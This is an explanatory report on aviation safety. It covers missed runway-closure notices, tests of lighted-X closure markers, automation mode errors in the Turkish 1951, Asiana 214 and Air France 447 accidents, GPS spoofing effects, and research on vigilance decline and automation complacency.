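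In September 2023, resurfacing at Melbourne Airport shortened runway 34 from 3,657 metres to 2,089 metres each night. A Malaysia Airlines Airbus A330 on 7 September and a Bamboo Airways Boeing 787 on 18 September both took off with thrust calculated for the full length. The A330 passed 7 metres above work vehicles and the 787 passed less than 5 metres above the worksite, both while people were working there, according to the ATSB's *Flight crews unaware of shortened runway before taking off over Melbourne Airport* (2025).

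The ATSB's investigation report *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025) found that both crews had the notice and had accessed an ATIS that gave the reduced length, but had written down only the weather. Their dispatchers had used the correct length in their calculations. Each aircraft could take off safely within that length at a higher thrust, so the dispatchers saw no restriction on the flight and did not highlight the works. Bamboo's dispatcher also wrote that there were no significant notices for the departure. Carelessness alone does not explain the crews' oversight, since the Malaysia Airlines crew had noticed a taxiway closure among the notices when they flew into Melbourne the night before their incident, and had asked controllers about it.

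### Long lists and missing confirmation

The relevant notice was always one item among many, with little to mark it as important. The NTSB points to the serial position effect, people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It also found other reports in which pilots blamed the format of flight information for their mistakes. Position in the list cannot fully explain the errors, though, because some pilots saw a relevant notice and had a plausible reason to disregard it. The Air Canada captain expected to land before the closure, the Brisbane captain expected to use 19L rather than 01R, and the Southwest crew thought they had found the only closure notice. Moving the notices to the top would have helped the Southwest crew more than the other two crews.

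Ranking notices by importance is also difficult because importance depends on what the crew is about to do. The Melbourne dispatchers treated a notice as important if it restricted the flight. The short runway didn't stop the flight from going ahead, but it mattered to the pilots because they had to enter its length into a calculation.

Controllers could have caught the omission at Melbourne, but their procedures did not require them to check that crews knew the runway length. Pilots are supposed to report the letter of the ATIS they have received, which confirms the version they have but does not show whether they noticed the runway length. Neither crew reported the letter when asking to taxi, and the controllers did not challenge them. When the Bamboo aircraft was already lined up, the tower controller mentioned that the ATIS had changed, but the crew did not review the new version.

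The ATSB has recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, review its standards for controllers' communications. Australian Flying's *Safety actions implemented after Melbourne runway excursion incidents* reports that Airservices Australia, which runs the country's air traffic control, has changed its own procedures. The most direct check would be for the controller to state the shortened length and the pilot to repeat it. This would take up radio time, which was scarce at San Francisco, but only on nights when a runway is shortened.

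### What the new NOTAM service changes

The United States issues more than 4 million aviation notices (NOTAMs) a year, or about 11,000 a day, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026). A failure of the FAA's old notice system grounded flights nationwide in January 2023. In mid-April 2026 the FAA shut that system down and moved thousands of users to the new NOTAM Management Service. It planned to retire a second old system later in the year.

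Less has changed for people who read notices. The FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs* says users can search, filter and sort notices, but the service does not rank them. The rules for writing notices stay the same, and the FAA will set a date for adopting the international format only after the transition. The FAA leaves plain language and graphics to the companies that make briefing software. The Portland notice could therefore appear today with the same abbreviations, among 31 others.

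Filters can also hide things. A pilot at Brisbane who searched only the headlines for "19L" would not have found the notice about 01R.

The FAA expects the service to "greatly improve safety". More reliable delivery would not have prevented any of these five events, because every crew had received the notice, but the digital format could help. Software that can read the runway, days and hours of a closure can draw it on an airport map or compare it with a flight plan. At Portland, such a comparison could have warned the Southwest crew that they planned to use runway 29 while it was closed.

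### Testing a lighted X

Airports can also mark a closure on the runway itself. At San Francisco, a flashing white X stood at the end of 28L, facing aircraft approaching that runway. The X was 20.5 feet across, and the runway was 200 feet wide. Neither the Air Canada pilots nor the Delta pilots remembered seeing it. The NTSB asked the FAA to find a more conspicuous way to mark a closed runway when a parallel one is open.

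Making the lighted X that marks a closed runway brighter does not necessarily help. Ohno, Litorja and Miller, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe complaints from pilots that glare from LED versions hides the shape. When 20 pilots viewed a scale model in the dark in the institute's laboratory tests, the X was easiest to see at an intensity of 100 to 300 candelas, the unit for the strength of a light in a given direction.

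The FAA then tried the markers from the air. King, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Lighted X Runway Closure Marker*, report on tests with 16 flight instructors in eight small Cessna aircraft at Cape May Airport, New Jersey. Earlier ground tests had narrowed 88 combinations of size, lamp, intensity and flash rate to 33. Over three days and nights in March 2024, the pilots flew repeated approaches to a taxiway that stood in for a closed runway. They noted how far away they were when they first saw a light, and again when they recognised it as an X. These were the average distances at night, in nautical miles:

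| Marker | First seen / recognised at 500 candelas | At 1,000 candelas | At 2,000 candelas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ft, incandescent | 5.0 / 2.9 | 9.0 / 3.0 | 9.9 / 2.7 |
| 20 ft, LED | 5.8 / 2.3 | 8.6 / 1.7 | 10.7 / 3.1 |
| 28 ft, incandescent | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.9 / 5.1 | 11.0 / 3.7 |
| 28 ft, LED | 7.7 / 3.1 | 8.5 / 3.5 | 11.0 / 3.2 |

Every average exceeded the required 1.5 nautical miles. Raising the intensity from 1,000 to 2,000 candelas let pilots see all four markers from further away, but they recognised the larger incandescent X later. With only 16 pilots, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

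King and colleagues recommend the 28-foot marker, at 1,000 to 2,000 candelas by night and 35,000 to 70,000 by day. The night range is far above the laboratory's, perhaps because the many other lights at a real airport make the X harder to notice. In a daytime comparison of LED markers, 12 of the 16 pilots preferred the larger size. At night, 12 of 16 also preferred a large LED X that flashed on for 1 second and off for half a second to an incandescent one that flashed on for 2.5 seconds and off for 2.5 seconds. The two markers differed in lamp type as well as timing, so the night comparison does not isolate the effect of the flash rate.

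At the Air Canada flight's speed near the airport, about 140 knots, a pilot who recognises an X from 1.5 nautical miles away has about 39 seconds before reaching it. That is enough time to abandon a landing, but the captain had lined up with the taxiway more than two miles earlier. Of the 12 combinations in the table, only the 28-foot incandescent X at 1,000 candelas had an average recognition distance clearly beyond that point.

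The task was also easier in the tests than at San Francisco, because the pilots knew to look for an X and flew straight towards it. Even so, one wrote after the first night flights that the task "Got better when we figured out where to see the X." A crew unaware of a closure would not be looking for an X, and it would be to one side of the strip they were approaching. They would have to notice it and then work out that the right-hand lit strip was not 28R.

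Earlier tests at Seattle-Tacoma and Palm Beach came closer to this situation. Pilots approached a runway with a marker on a nearby taxiway, and they saw a lighted X from an average of 4.5 nautical miles away, according to *Airport Safety Research*. However, that X was on the surface pilots were supposed to avoid, and nobody could have put one on taxiway C at San Francisco because it was in use.

### Notices beforehand or markers at the runway?

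A notice gives the crew time to choose another runway or recalculate the thrust, but they may have to remember it hours later, when they are tired or busy. A marker can warn a crew that never took in the notice, if they see it early enough to act. At Brisbane, the cones became visible to the first officer only when the aircraft was moving at 100 knots. At Melbourne, the ATSB judged that the worksite lights were probably detectable from the start of the runway, but they were not designed to show how much runway was left.

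A sign at the runway entrance would be better placed, because a crew can still stop there and repeat the calculation. ICAO's airport standards now include conspicuous signs for temporary changes in runway length, and the ATSB reports that trials in other countries had some success.

Temporary signs and markings can also be wrong or confusing. The distance sign where the Brisbane crew entered the runway overstated the available distance. At Adelaide in 2025, confusing temporary markings and lights led several crews to misidentify the start of a runway, according to the ATSB findings in AeroInside's *Virgin Australia B738 at Adelaide on Apr 11th 2025, insufficient takeoff distance* (2025).

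Suppose, for illustration, that crews overlook one closure notice in 1,000 and that a marker alerts nine in ten of those crews. One closure in 10,000 would then go unnoticed. But the marker's success rate has to be measured with crews who do not know about the closure, and the Cape May pilots knew what to look for. Crews who have missed a notice may also be tired or rushed, which makes them more likely to miss the marker too.

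A cockpit alert depends less on where the crew is looking. At the NTSB's request, the equipment maker Honeywell simulated the Air Canada approach with a system that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the airport. The system gave the spoken warning "Caution Taxiway" at 235 feet, about 14 seconds before the real crew began to climb away. The simulation did not test how quickly tired pilots would respond to the warning.

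## What happens when cockpit automation works from wrong data or in an unexpected mode?

The crews who didn't notice that runways were closed were mistaken about the airport, but their aircraft did what they commanded. In other accidents, the aircraft did something the crew had not commanded, or stopped doing something they relied on.

### Which system controls the speed?

Airliners divide automatic flight among three systems. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a descent path. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which set engine power. The flight management system stores the route, calculates the aircraft's position, and supplies targets to the other two. Pilots can also set targets by hand on a control panel.

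Either the autopilot or the autothrottle can control speed, because an aircraft can slow down by raising its nose or by reducing thrust. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that in some 737 modes, such as climb, thrust stays at a set level and the autopilot controls speed by changing the angle of climb. On an approach, the autopilot follows the path to the runway and the autothrottle controls speed. Short labels at the top of each pilot's main display show which modes are active.

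A mode label doesn't show whether the mode suits the situation or whether the measurements behind it are correct. The aircraft's behaviour can also be ambiguous. An aircraft slowing with its engines at idle looks the same whether the autothrottle is bringing it to the target speed or has stopped controlling speed. The difference shows only when the speed falls below the target.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a wrong height

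On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was far above the ground. When the system detects that the left altimeter has failed, a red flag appears on the captain's display and the autothrottle switches to the right altimeter. But the system accepted −8 feet as a valid reading, so no flag appeared and the autothrottle kept using the left altimeter.

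Just before touchdown in an automatic landing, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and pulls the thrust levers back to idle. It does so when the radio height is below 27 feet, the wing flaps are extended beyond a certain point, and the autopilot is not holding an altitude. The false reading met the height condition, and the crew had already extended the flaps. When they began their descent from 2,000 feet, the autopilot was no longer holding an altitude, so the autothrottle moved the thrust levers to idle. The right-hand autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was reading correctly, so it continued to fly the approach while the autothrottle reduced thrust for landing.

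Idle thrust did not look wrong at that moment. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway closer in than usual and left it at 2,000 feet, above the normal descent path. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, which requires very little power. These are the cues they had over the next 100 seconds, with approximate times:

| Seconds after leaving 2,000 feet | Cue | Time left before the stall warning |
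|---|---|---|
| 2 | The autothrottle label changes to "RETARD" and stays there | 98 s |
| 60 | The flaps are at their landing setting, but the thrust levers stay at idle | 40 s |
| 76 | Airspeed falls below the selected 144 knots | 24 s |
| 85 | The nose rises above its usual angle for an approach | 15 s |
| 90 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes | 9 s |
| 100 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall | None |

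A stall occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. As speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path, which brought the aircraft closer to a stall. Bainbridge described this danger, in which automatic control hides a fault by compensating for it.

The earliest cue, the label "RETARD", was also the weakest. Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher who investigated the crew's actions for the Dutch Safety Board, points out in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) that the label also appears in an ordinary descent mode. A pilot who read it would have found it consistent with what the aircraft was doing. For a little over a minute, everything else was consistent too. After that, to discover the fault, the crew had to notice that the thrust had not come back up, which was easy to overlook because it was an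 absence, like the runway lights missing from taxiway C at San Francisco.

The crew knew that something was wrong with an altimeter. False landing-gear warnings had sounded several times during the descent, the captain had remarked "radio altimeter", and the third pilot mentioned the failure about 70 seconds before the stall warning. But their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, so they lacked the knowledge to understand what the failure meant. Dekker argues that they may have believed they were protected because they were using the right-hand autopilot and its computer.

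That does not explain the last 24 seconds, when the aircraft lost 37 knots. The pilots were working through the landing checklist, and the third pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. The captain called out "500 feet" from the right side of the display while the left side showed that the aircraft was flying about 19 knots too slowly. The Dutch Safety Board could not fully explain why nobody noticed. It suggests that the display contributed, because pilots could judge speed from the pointer's position on older round dials but have to read a number on a moving tape.

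The crew could still have recovered when the stall warning began at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but apparently let go when the captain took over the controls. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. By the time one of the pilots selected full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

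The two investigations draw different lessons. The Dutch Safety Board notes that the airline's rules required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, since the aircraft was not yet stable and the checklist was incomplete. Dekker finds no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and criticises Boeing's advice after the accident for, in effect, telling crews to watch the automation harder. He argues that this advice leaves in place a design in which one faulty sensor can start the sequence. The rule about abandoning approaches does have the advantage that it would have worked even if nobody understood the fault.

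Boeing's safety review board had considered this fault in 2004, after two incidents in which the same mode engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that the problem was not a safety issue, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. Two more Turkish Airlines flights had similar problems shortly before the accident, but their crews did not report them because the fault did not recur on the return flight. None of the 550 safety reports that the airline's pilots filed in 2008 mentioned the altimeter problem. When crews recovered without reporting the problem, the airline and Boeing lost evidence of how often crews had to intervene.

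### Asiana 214: a mode that did not hold speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. No sensor had misled the crew. A trainee captain was flying, an experienced 777 captain was supervising on a first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer was observing. The airport's instrument landing system was not providing vertical guidance, so the crew were flying a visual approach, and they were too high.

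To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The trainee had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into "HOLD". In that mode, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed.

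The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) found that none of the three pilots noticed the change to "HOLD". Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014) reports from the investigation that the trainee believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected speed. Other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings, and Boeing's documentation described the system inadequately. Noticing the change might not have prevented this mode error, because a pilot with the trainee's beliefs could have read "HOLD" and still expected the engines to speed up.

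The system was also hard to predict because the autothrottle's behavior depended on the pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and held the correct 137 knots. The crew switched them on and off during the approach, partly following an informal practice at the airline, but at least one was always on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation from the investigation, reports that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this effect.

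At 500 feet, the aircraft was losing speed with its thrust at idle. It was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. A quick look at the instruments would still have been reassuring, because the airspeed was exactly the correct 137 knots and the approach lights beside the runway showed the aircraft only slightly high. It was about to be both too slow and too low, and the runway was 1.3 nautical miles away, or roughly 35 seconds at that speed.

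The trainee did not monitor the airspeed for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor did not monitor it for at least 17. When the instructor said "It's low", the trainee apparently thought this meant the flight path and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. A warning sounded at 120 knots, but the aircraft's low-speed alert was intended for cruise, where a crew has thousands of feet to recover. The instructor called out "speed" at about 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust, but the engines could no longer produce enough power in time.

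The pilots did not look at the airspeed for long enough, and the trainee misunderstood what the autothrottle would do. The misunderstanding helps explain the poor monitoring, because a pilot has less reason to check a speed that he believes the automation is controlling. The NTSB also cites workload and fatigue, so the misunderstanding may not have been enough by itself. Robert Sumwalt, a board member with 24 years' experience as an airline pilot, said he did not think the crew were incompetent. According to AOPA, he thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do.

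As at Amsterdam, the airline's rules required the crew to abandon an unstable approach. Following that rule could have saved both flights even if the crews hadn't correctly diagnosed the problem. But Lacagnina quotes the investigators' estimate that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Nearly all of those landings end safely, and each one gives pilots another reason to think that continuing is acceptable.

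### Air France 447: an open disconnection

Crews can also be unable to understand what the aircraft is doing when the automation visibly shuts off. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed measurements no longer agreed, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m.

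The captain was on a rest break, and two copilots were at the controls. One immediately said "I have the controls". Within 11 seconds, the other said that they had lost the speeds. Unlike the crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco, they noticed the problem quickly. But they did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which relies on known combinations of nose angle and thrust.

The copilot who was flying raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees in roughly ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot saw the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of false readings, the left-hand speed display became correct again. The recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, so nobody knows what speed the pilot flying saw during that period.

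At 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept raising the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned to the cockpit, it was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up.

The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the measured speeds had become invalid. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. A crew who had not recognised the stall could therefore take the silence as an improvement and the renewed warning as a sign that lowering the nose was a mistake.

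The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, more than twice as long as the descent from 2,000 feet at Amsterdam. The extra time did not help because they never recognised the stall. The investigators, quoted in Flying, described a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". All three pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, though not under these conditions.

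The disconnection alerted the crew that they now had to fly the aircraft, but it did not indicate why. At the same time, the flight-control rules changed, and the crew received several messages and false speed readings.

### Do pilots look at the mode labels?

Accident investigators usually have to infer what pilots looked at, but a simulator study published in 2007 by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens measured it with eye tracking. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario containing difficult events involving the automation. The researchers also recorded the pilots' actions and examined their understanding of the system.

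The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out how the aircraft would behave. The sample was small and came from one type of aircraft, and the scenario included more problems than an ordinary flight, so the results cannot show how often airline pilots miss mode changes in service. They do show that experienced pilots miss mode changes even when neither fatigue nor one pilot's misunderstanding is the cause.

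Looking mainly at speed and altitude is a sensible strategy, but only if the pilot keeps looking. Most mode changes are harmless, and one that causes trouble will eventually affect the speed or altitude. At Amsterdam and San Francisco, the crews missed the mode label and then failed to catch the falling speed. The mode label would have given them more time, but the speed was easier to interpret, because a pilot who sees 125 knots when it should be 144 can tell something is wrong without knowing how the autothrottle chooses its modes.

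The results also limit what eye-tracking can establish. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the 2007 study as evidence that people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. They add that people may know something they have not looked at. For instance, a pilot might learn of a mode change from a colleague.

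### False satellite positions

Spoofing causes aircraft systems to accept a false value as valid, as the altimeter did on the Turkish Airlines flight. A satellite-navigation receiver supplies position, height and time to many systems, so one false signal can cause several errors at once.

The flight management system normally combines the satellite position with estimates from ground radio beacons and from inertial sensors, which calculate movement from the aircraft's accelerations and rotations. If the system gives too much weight to a false satellite position, the map display shows the aircraft in the wrong place. A gradual drift is harder to notice than a sudden jump of 50 miles, because the autopilot steers to keep the calculated position on the planned route. The aircraft symbol stays on the line while the aircraft itself moves away from the route. Airliners also broadcast their satellite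 position, so air traffic controllers may receive the same error.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* went aground in much the same way near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, although nobody had tampered with its signals. The cable to its satellite antenna came loose soon after it left Bermuda, and the receiver began to estimate position from the ship's heading and speed. The only lasting sign of the change was small letters on the receiver's screen. The autopilot steered by this estimate for about 34 hours while wind and current pushed the ship off course, until it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The officers checked their position regularly, but they used information from the same receiver. They also mistook one buoy for another they expected to pass.

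OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, reported in *GPS Spoofing* (2024) that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day that summer, up from 300 a day earlier in the year. It called this a 500% increase, but a rise from 300 to 1,500 is an increase of 400%. It identified affected areas around the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Baltic, and the border between India and Pakistan.

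OPSGROUP also surveyed flight crews, and about 70% of the almost 2,000 respondents rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. Crews who had experienced spoofing may have been more likely to respond, and the survey measured concern, not how often spoofing endangered aircraft. The group recommended keeping enough ground-based radio beacons for aircraft to navigate without satellites. This would preserve an independent source of position, something the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not use.

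### When terrain warnings are false

A false position can trigger one of the most urgent alarms in the cockpit. Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground, and sound a "pull up" alarm if the aircraft appears to be heading for a mountain. If spoofing moves the calculated position to a mountainous area, or makes the calculated height too low, the alarm can sound when the aircraft is far above the ground.

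The warnings may continue long after the aircraft has left the area. Some receivers do not recover properly when genuine signals return. False data may also have affected the inertial position, which crews on many aircraft cannot fully reset until they land. A crew that flew through spoofing over the Black Sea may therefore get a false terrain warning hours later, while approaching an airport where satellite signals are normal, and may no longer connect the warning with the spoofing.

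At cruising altitude, a crew can often prove that the terrain warning is false, because an aircraft at 35,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth. The pilots can then safely cancel the warning and continue. But each time they do, they practise ignoring a warning that normally requires an immediate climb. Near high ground in cloud or at night, they can't prove that the warning is false, and ignoring it could kill everyone on board.

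The odds alone do not justify ignoring a warning in those conditions. Pulling up is worthwhile whenever:

chance that the warning is true > cost of an unnecessary climb ÷ cost of hitting the ground

Suppose, for illustration, that hitting the ground is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. The crew should then pull up if there is more than one chance in 100,000 that the warning is true. Even if 999 out of every 1,000 warnings were false, climbing would be the right choice by a wide margin. But after several false warnings, crews learn from experience that nothing happens when they ignore one, and repeated false alarms tend to make people respond more slowly or less often.

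Crews can switch off the map-based warnings on many aircraft before they enter a spoofed area. This prevents false alarms, but also true ones until somebody remembers to switch the system back on. Older ground-proximity warnings that use the radio altimeter keep working, but they detect only the ground beneath the aircraft and may give little notice of a steep slope ahead. In clear air, a pilot who doubts a terrain warning can look out of the window. OPSGROUP warned in September 2024 that the risk would rise as winter approached, because spoofing had increased during months of mostly good weather.

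## Does reliable automation make people monitor less, and is that a mistake?

The pilots at Amsterdam and San Francisco stopped checking their airspeed, which they expected the automation to control. Psychologists have studied lapses in monitoring since the 1940s. In their first experiments, people had to keep watching a dull display, with no automation involved.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on their radar screens. The radar operators were well trained and had every reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on teams such as tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

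In Mackworth's "clock test", observers watched a pointer move around a dial in steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. This was the first laboratory measurement of the vigilance decrement, which later researchers found with many other kinds of signal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) shows results from three laboratories whose observers watched for about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

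Vigilance can decline well before the half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from Mackworth's work, so the limit does not mark a safe period. In many experiments the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. On very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the session, or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or prevented the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

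### Why does detection fall?

Observers may report fewer signals because, like Ford's engineers, they demand stronger evidence before they respond, even if they can see the signals as well as before. This stricter standard reduces both hits and false alarms. Most experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found this shift, and many found no loss in the ability to tell signals from other events. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 later studies and concluded that this ability usually declines too.

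Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. In many modern tasks, observers make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become more cautious, their hits can fall with no matching drop in false alarms, so the standard calculation wrongly shows a loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but don't think it justifies dismissing every reported loss. Some recent analyses also point to lapses, periods when the observer doesn't respond even to obvious signals.

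Some of the extra caution may be sensible. The psychologist Angus Craig examined 30 studies and found that observers tend to report more signals than there are at first, then reduce their reports towards the true number. Someone who has learned that signals are rare should need stronger evidence before reporting one.

Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining decline. One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. This fits the finding that performance declines more steeply when events come faster, even when the same proportion of them are signals. It fits less well with Mackworth's telephone call, because answering a phone gives the person little rest.

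According to underload theories, the task instead gives people too little to do, so they withdraw effort or respond mechanically. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although people missed many signals throughout. But when Harry Jerison had observers monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal.

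A third theory is that the mind wanders to something more interesting. This would explain lapses, and it is compatible with either of the other theories, because tired people and bored people both daydream. But boredom with an experiment may not fully explain the decline, because jumping spiders show a similar one. In one experiment, their detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes.

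Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the results. The cause still matters in practice because it determines whether a monitor needs less to do, to relieve exhaustion, or more, to correct underload.

### An aid that missed two conflicts

Mackworth's observers had to find every signal themselves, whereas people monitoring automation only have to catch the few it misses. An early test of whether this makes people watch less closely found almost no effect.

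Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. It showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. For half of the students, a computer aid announced these pairs. The researchers had programmed it to miss two of the 24 pairs, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. They told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that an important part of their job was to act as its backup. The other students had no aid. For the two pairs that the aid missed, the results were:

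| | Early pair: noticed by | Average time | Late pair: noticed by | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s | 15 of 20 | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 s | 16 of 20 | 23.9 s |

Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make people less watchful, especially towards the end. Instead, the only clear difference between the groups was a delay in noticing the early pair. Both groups' detection worsened by almost the same amount over the two hours.

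The researchers suggested that the students took their role as backup seriously and worked to keep watching. Two features of the task probably helped. The students had nothing else to do, so they gained nothing by looking away from the radar. They also had to watch for a fault that the aid did not announce, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Anyone scanning for Xs was already looking at the altitudes and had a good chance of noticing two that matched.

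The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 40 opportunities in each group, detection rates of 87.5% and 90% are compatible with the group with the aid truly being about 15 percentage points worse, but not 50 points worse, which is roughly the difference the next experiment found.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and were responsible for a set of engine gauges. Automation was supposed to detect and correct any malfunction on the gauges, and participants had to notice and correct any it missed.

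The researchers varied the automation's reliability. For some participants it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes (88%), and for others it caught 9 (56%). For another group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Each participant completed four half-hour sessions.

People using automation with constant reliability noticed 33% of its failures, while people using automation with alternating reliability noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the failures whether the reliability was constant or alternating. The people in the main experiment could therefore have seen the failures, but they were attending to something else.

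The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, with the same average performance in both, so the result does not quite show that more reliable automation gets less attention. The 33% figure includes people whose automation missed 7 malfunctions in every 16, so frequent failures did not by themselves keep people watching. Alternating reliability may have helped because each period of low reliability reminded people that the automation could fail, before they got used to leaving it alone.

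The failures were also far more frequent than in most real systems. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early. This is closer to the situation of a driver or pilot whose automation has never failed before. It also shows that the vigilance decrement and complacency can act together, since participants became even less likely to check a neglected gauge as time passed.

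Competing work most likely explains the difference from Thackray and Touchstone's result. Their aid caught 92% of the pairs, so it was at least as reliable as the better automation in the 1993 experiment. Their students also had 90 seconds to notice each pair, long enough for an occasional glance to catch it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

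Reports from real flights are consistent with this. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents that crews and others reported to a US aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. The most common failure of situation awareness was not monitoring something, and the most common reason for that was distraction by another task. The crew at Amsterdam were also busy with another task, a checklist, when their speed fell.

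### What do pilots think about while the automation flies?

Experimenters choose the tasks for laboratory participants, but airline pilots can decide what to do with the time automation saves. Instructors hope they will use it to think ahead. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) tested whether pilots do this by asking them.

Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours, flew a simulated arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the flight management computer plan and fly the descent, or they could decide when to descend and enter each altitude and speed on the control panel themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated, such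 as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times.

| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other flight matters | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the target altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| A pilot operating the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
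| Neither pilot operating them | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought ahead more at the higher level of automation, as instructors hope, and thoughts unrelated to the flight were about as common at either level. Those unrelated thoughts depended more on whether the flight was going well and whether anyone was handling the controls. Of the 43 answers given while a pilot was using the control panel or programming the computer, only one concerned something other than the flight.

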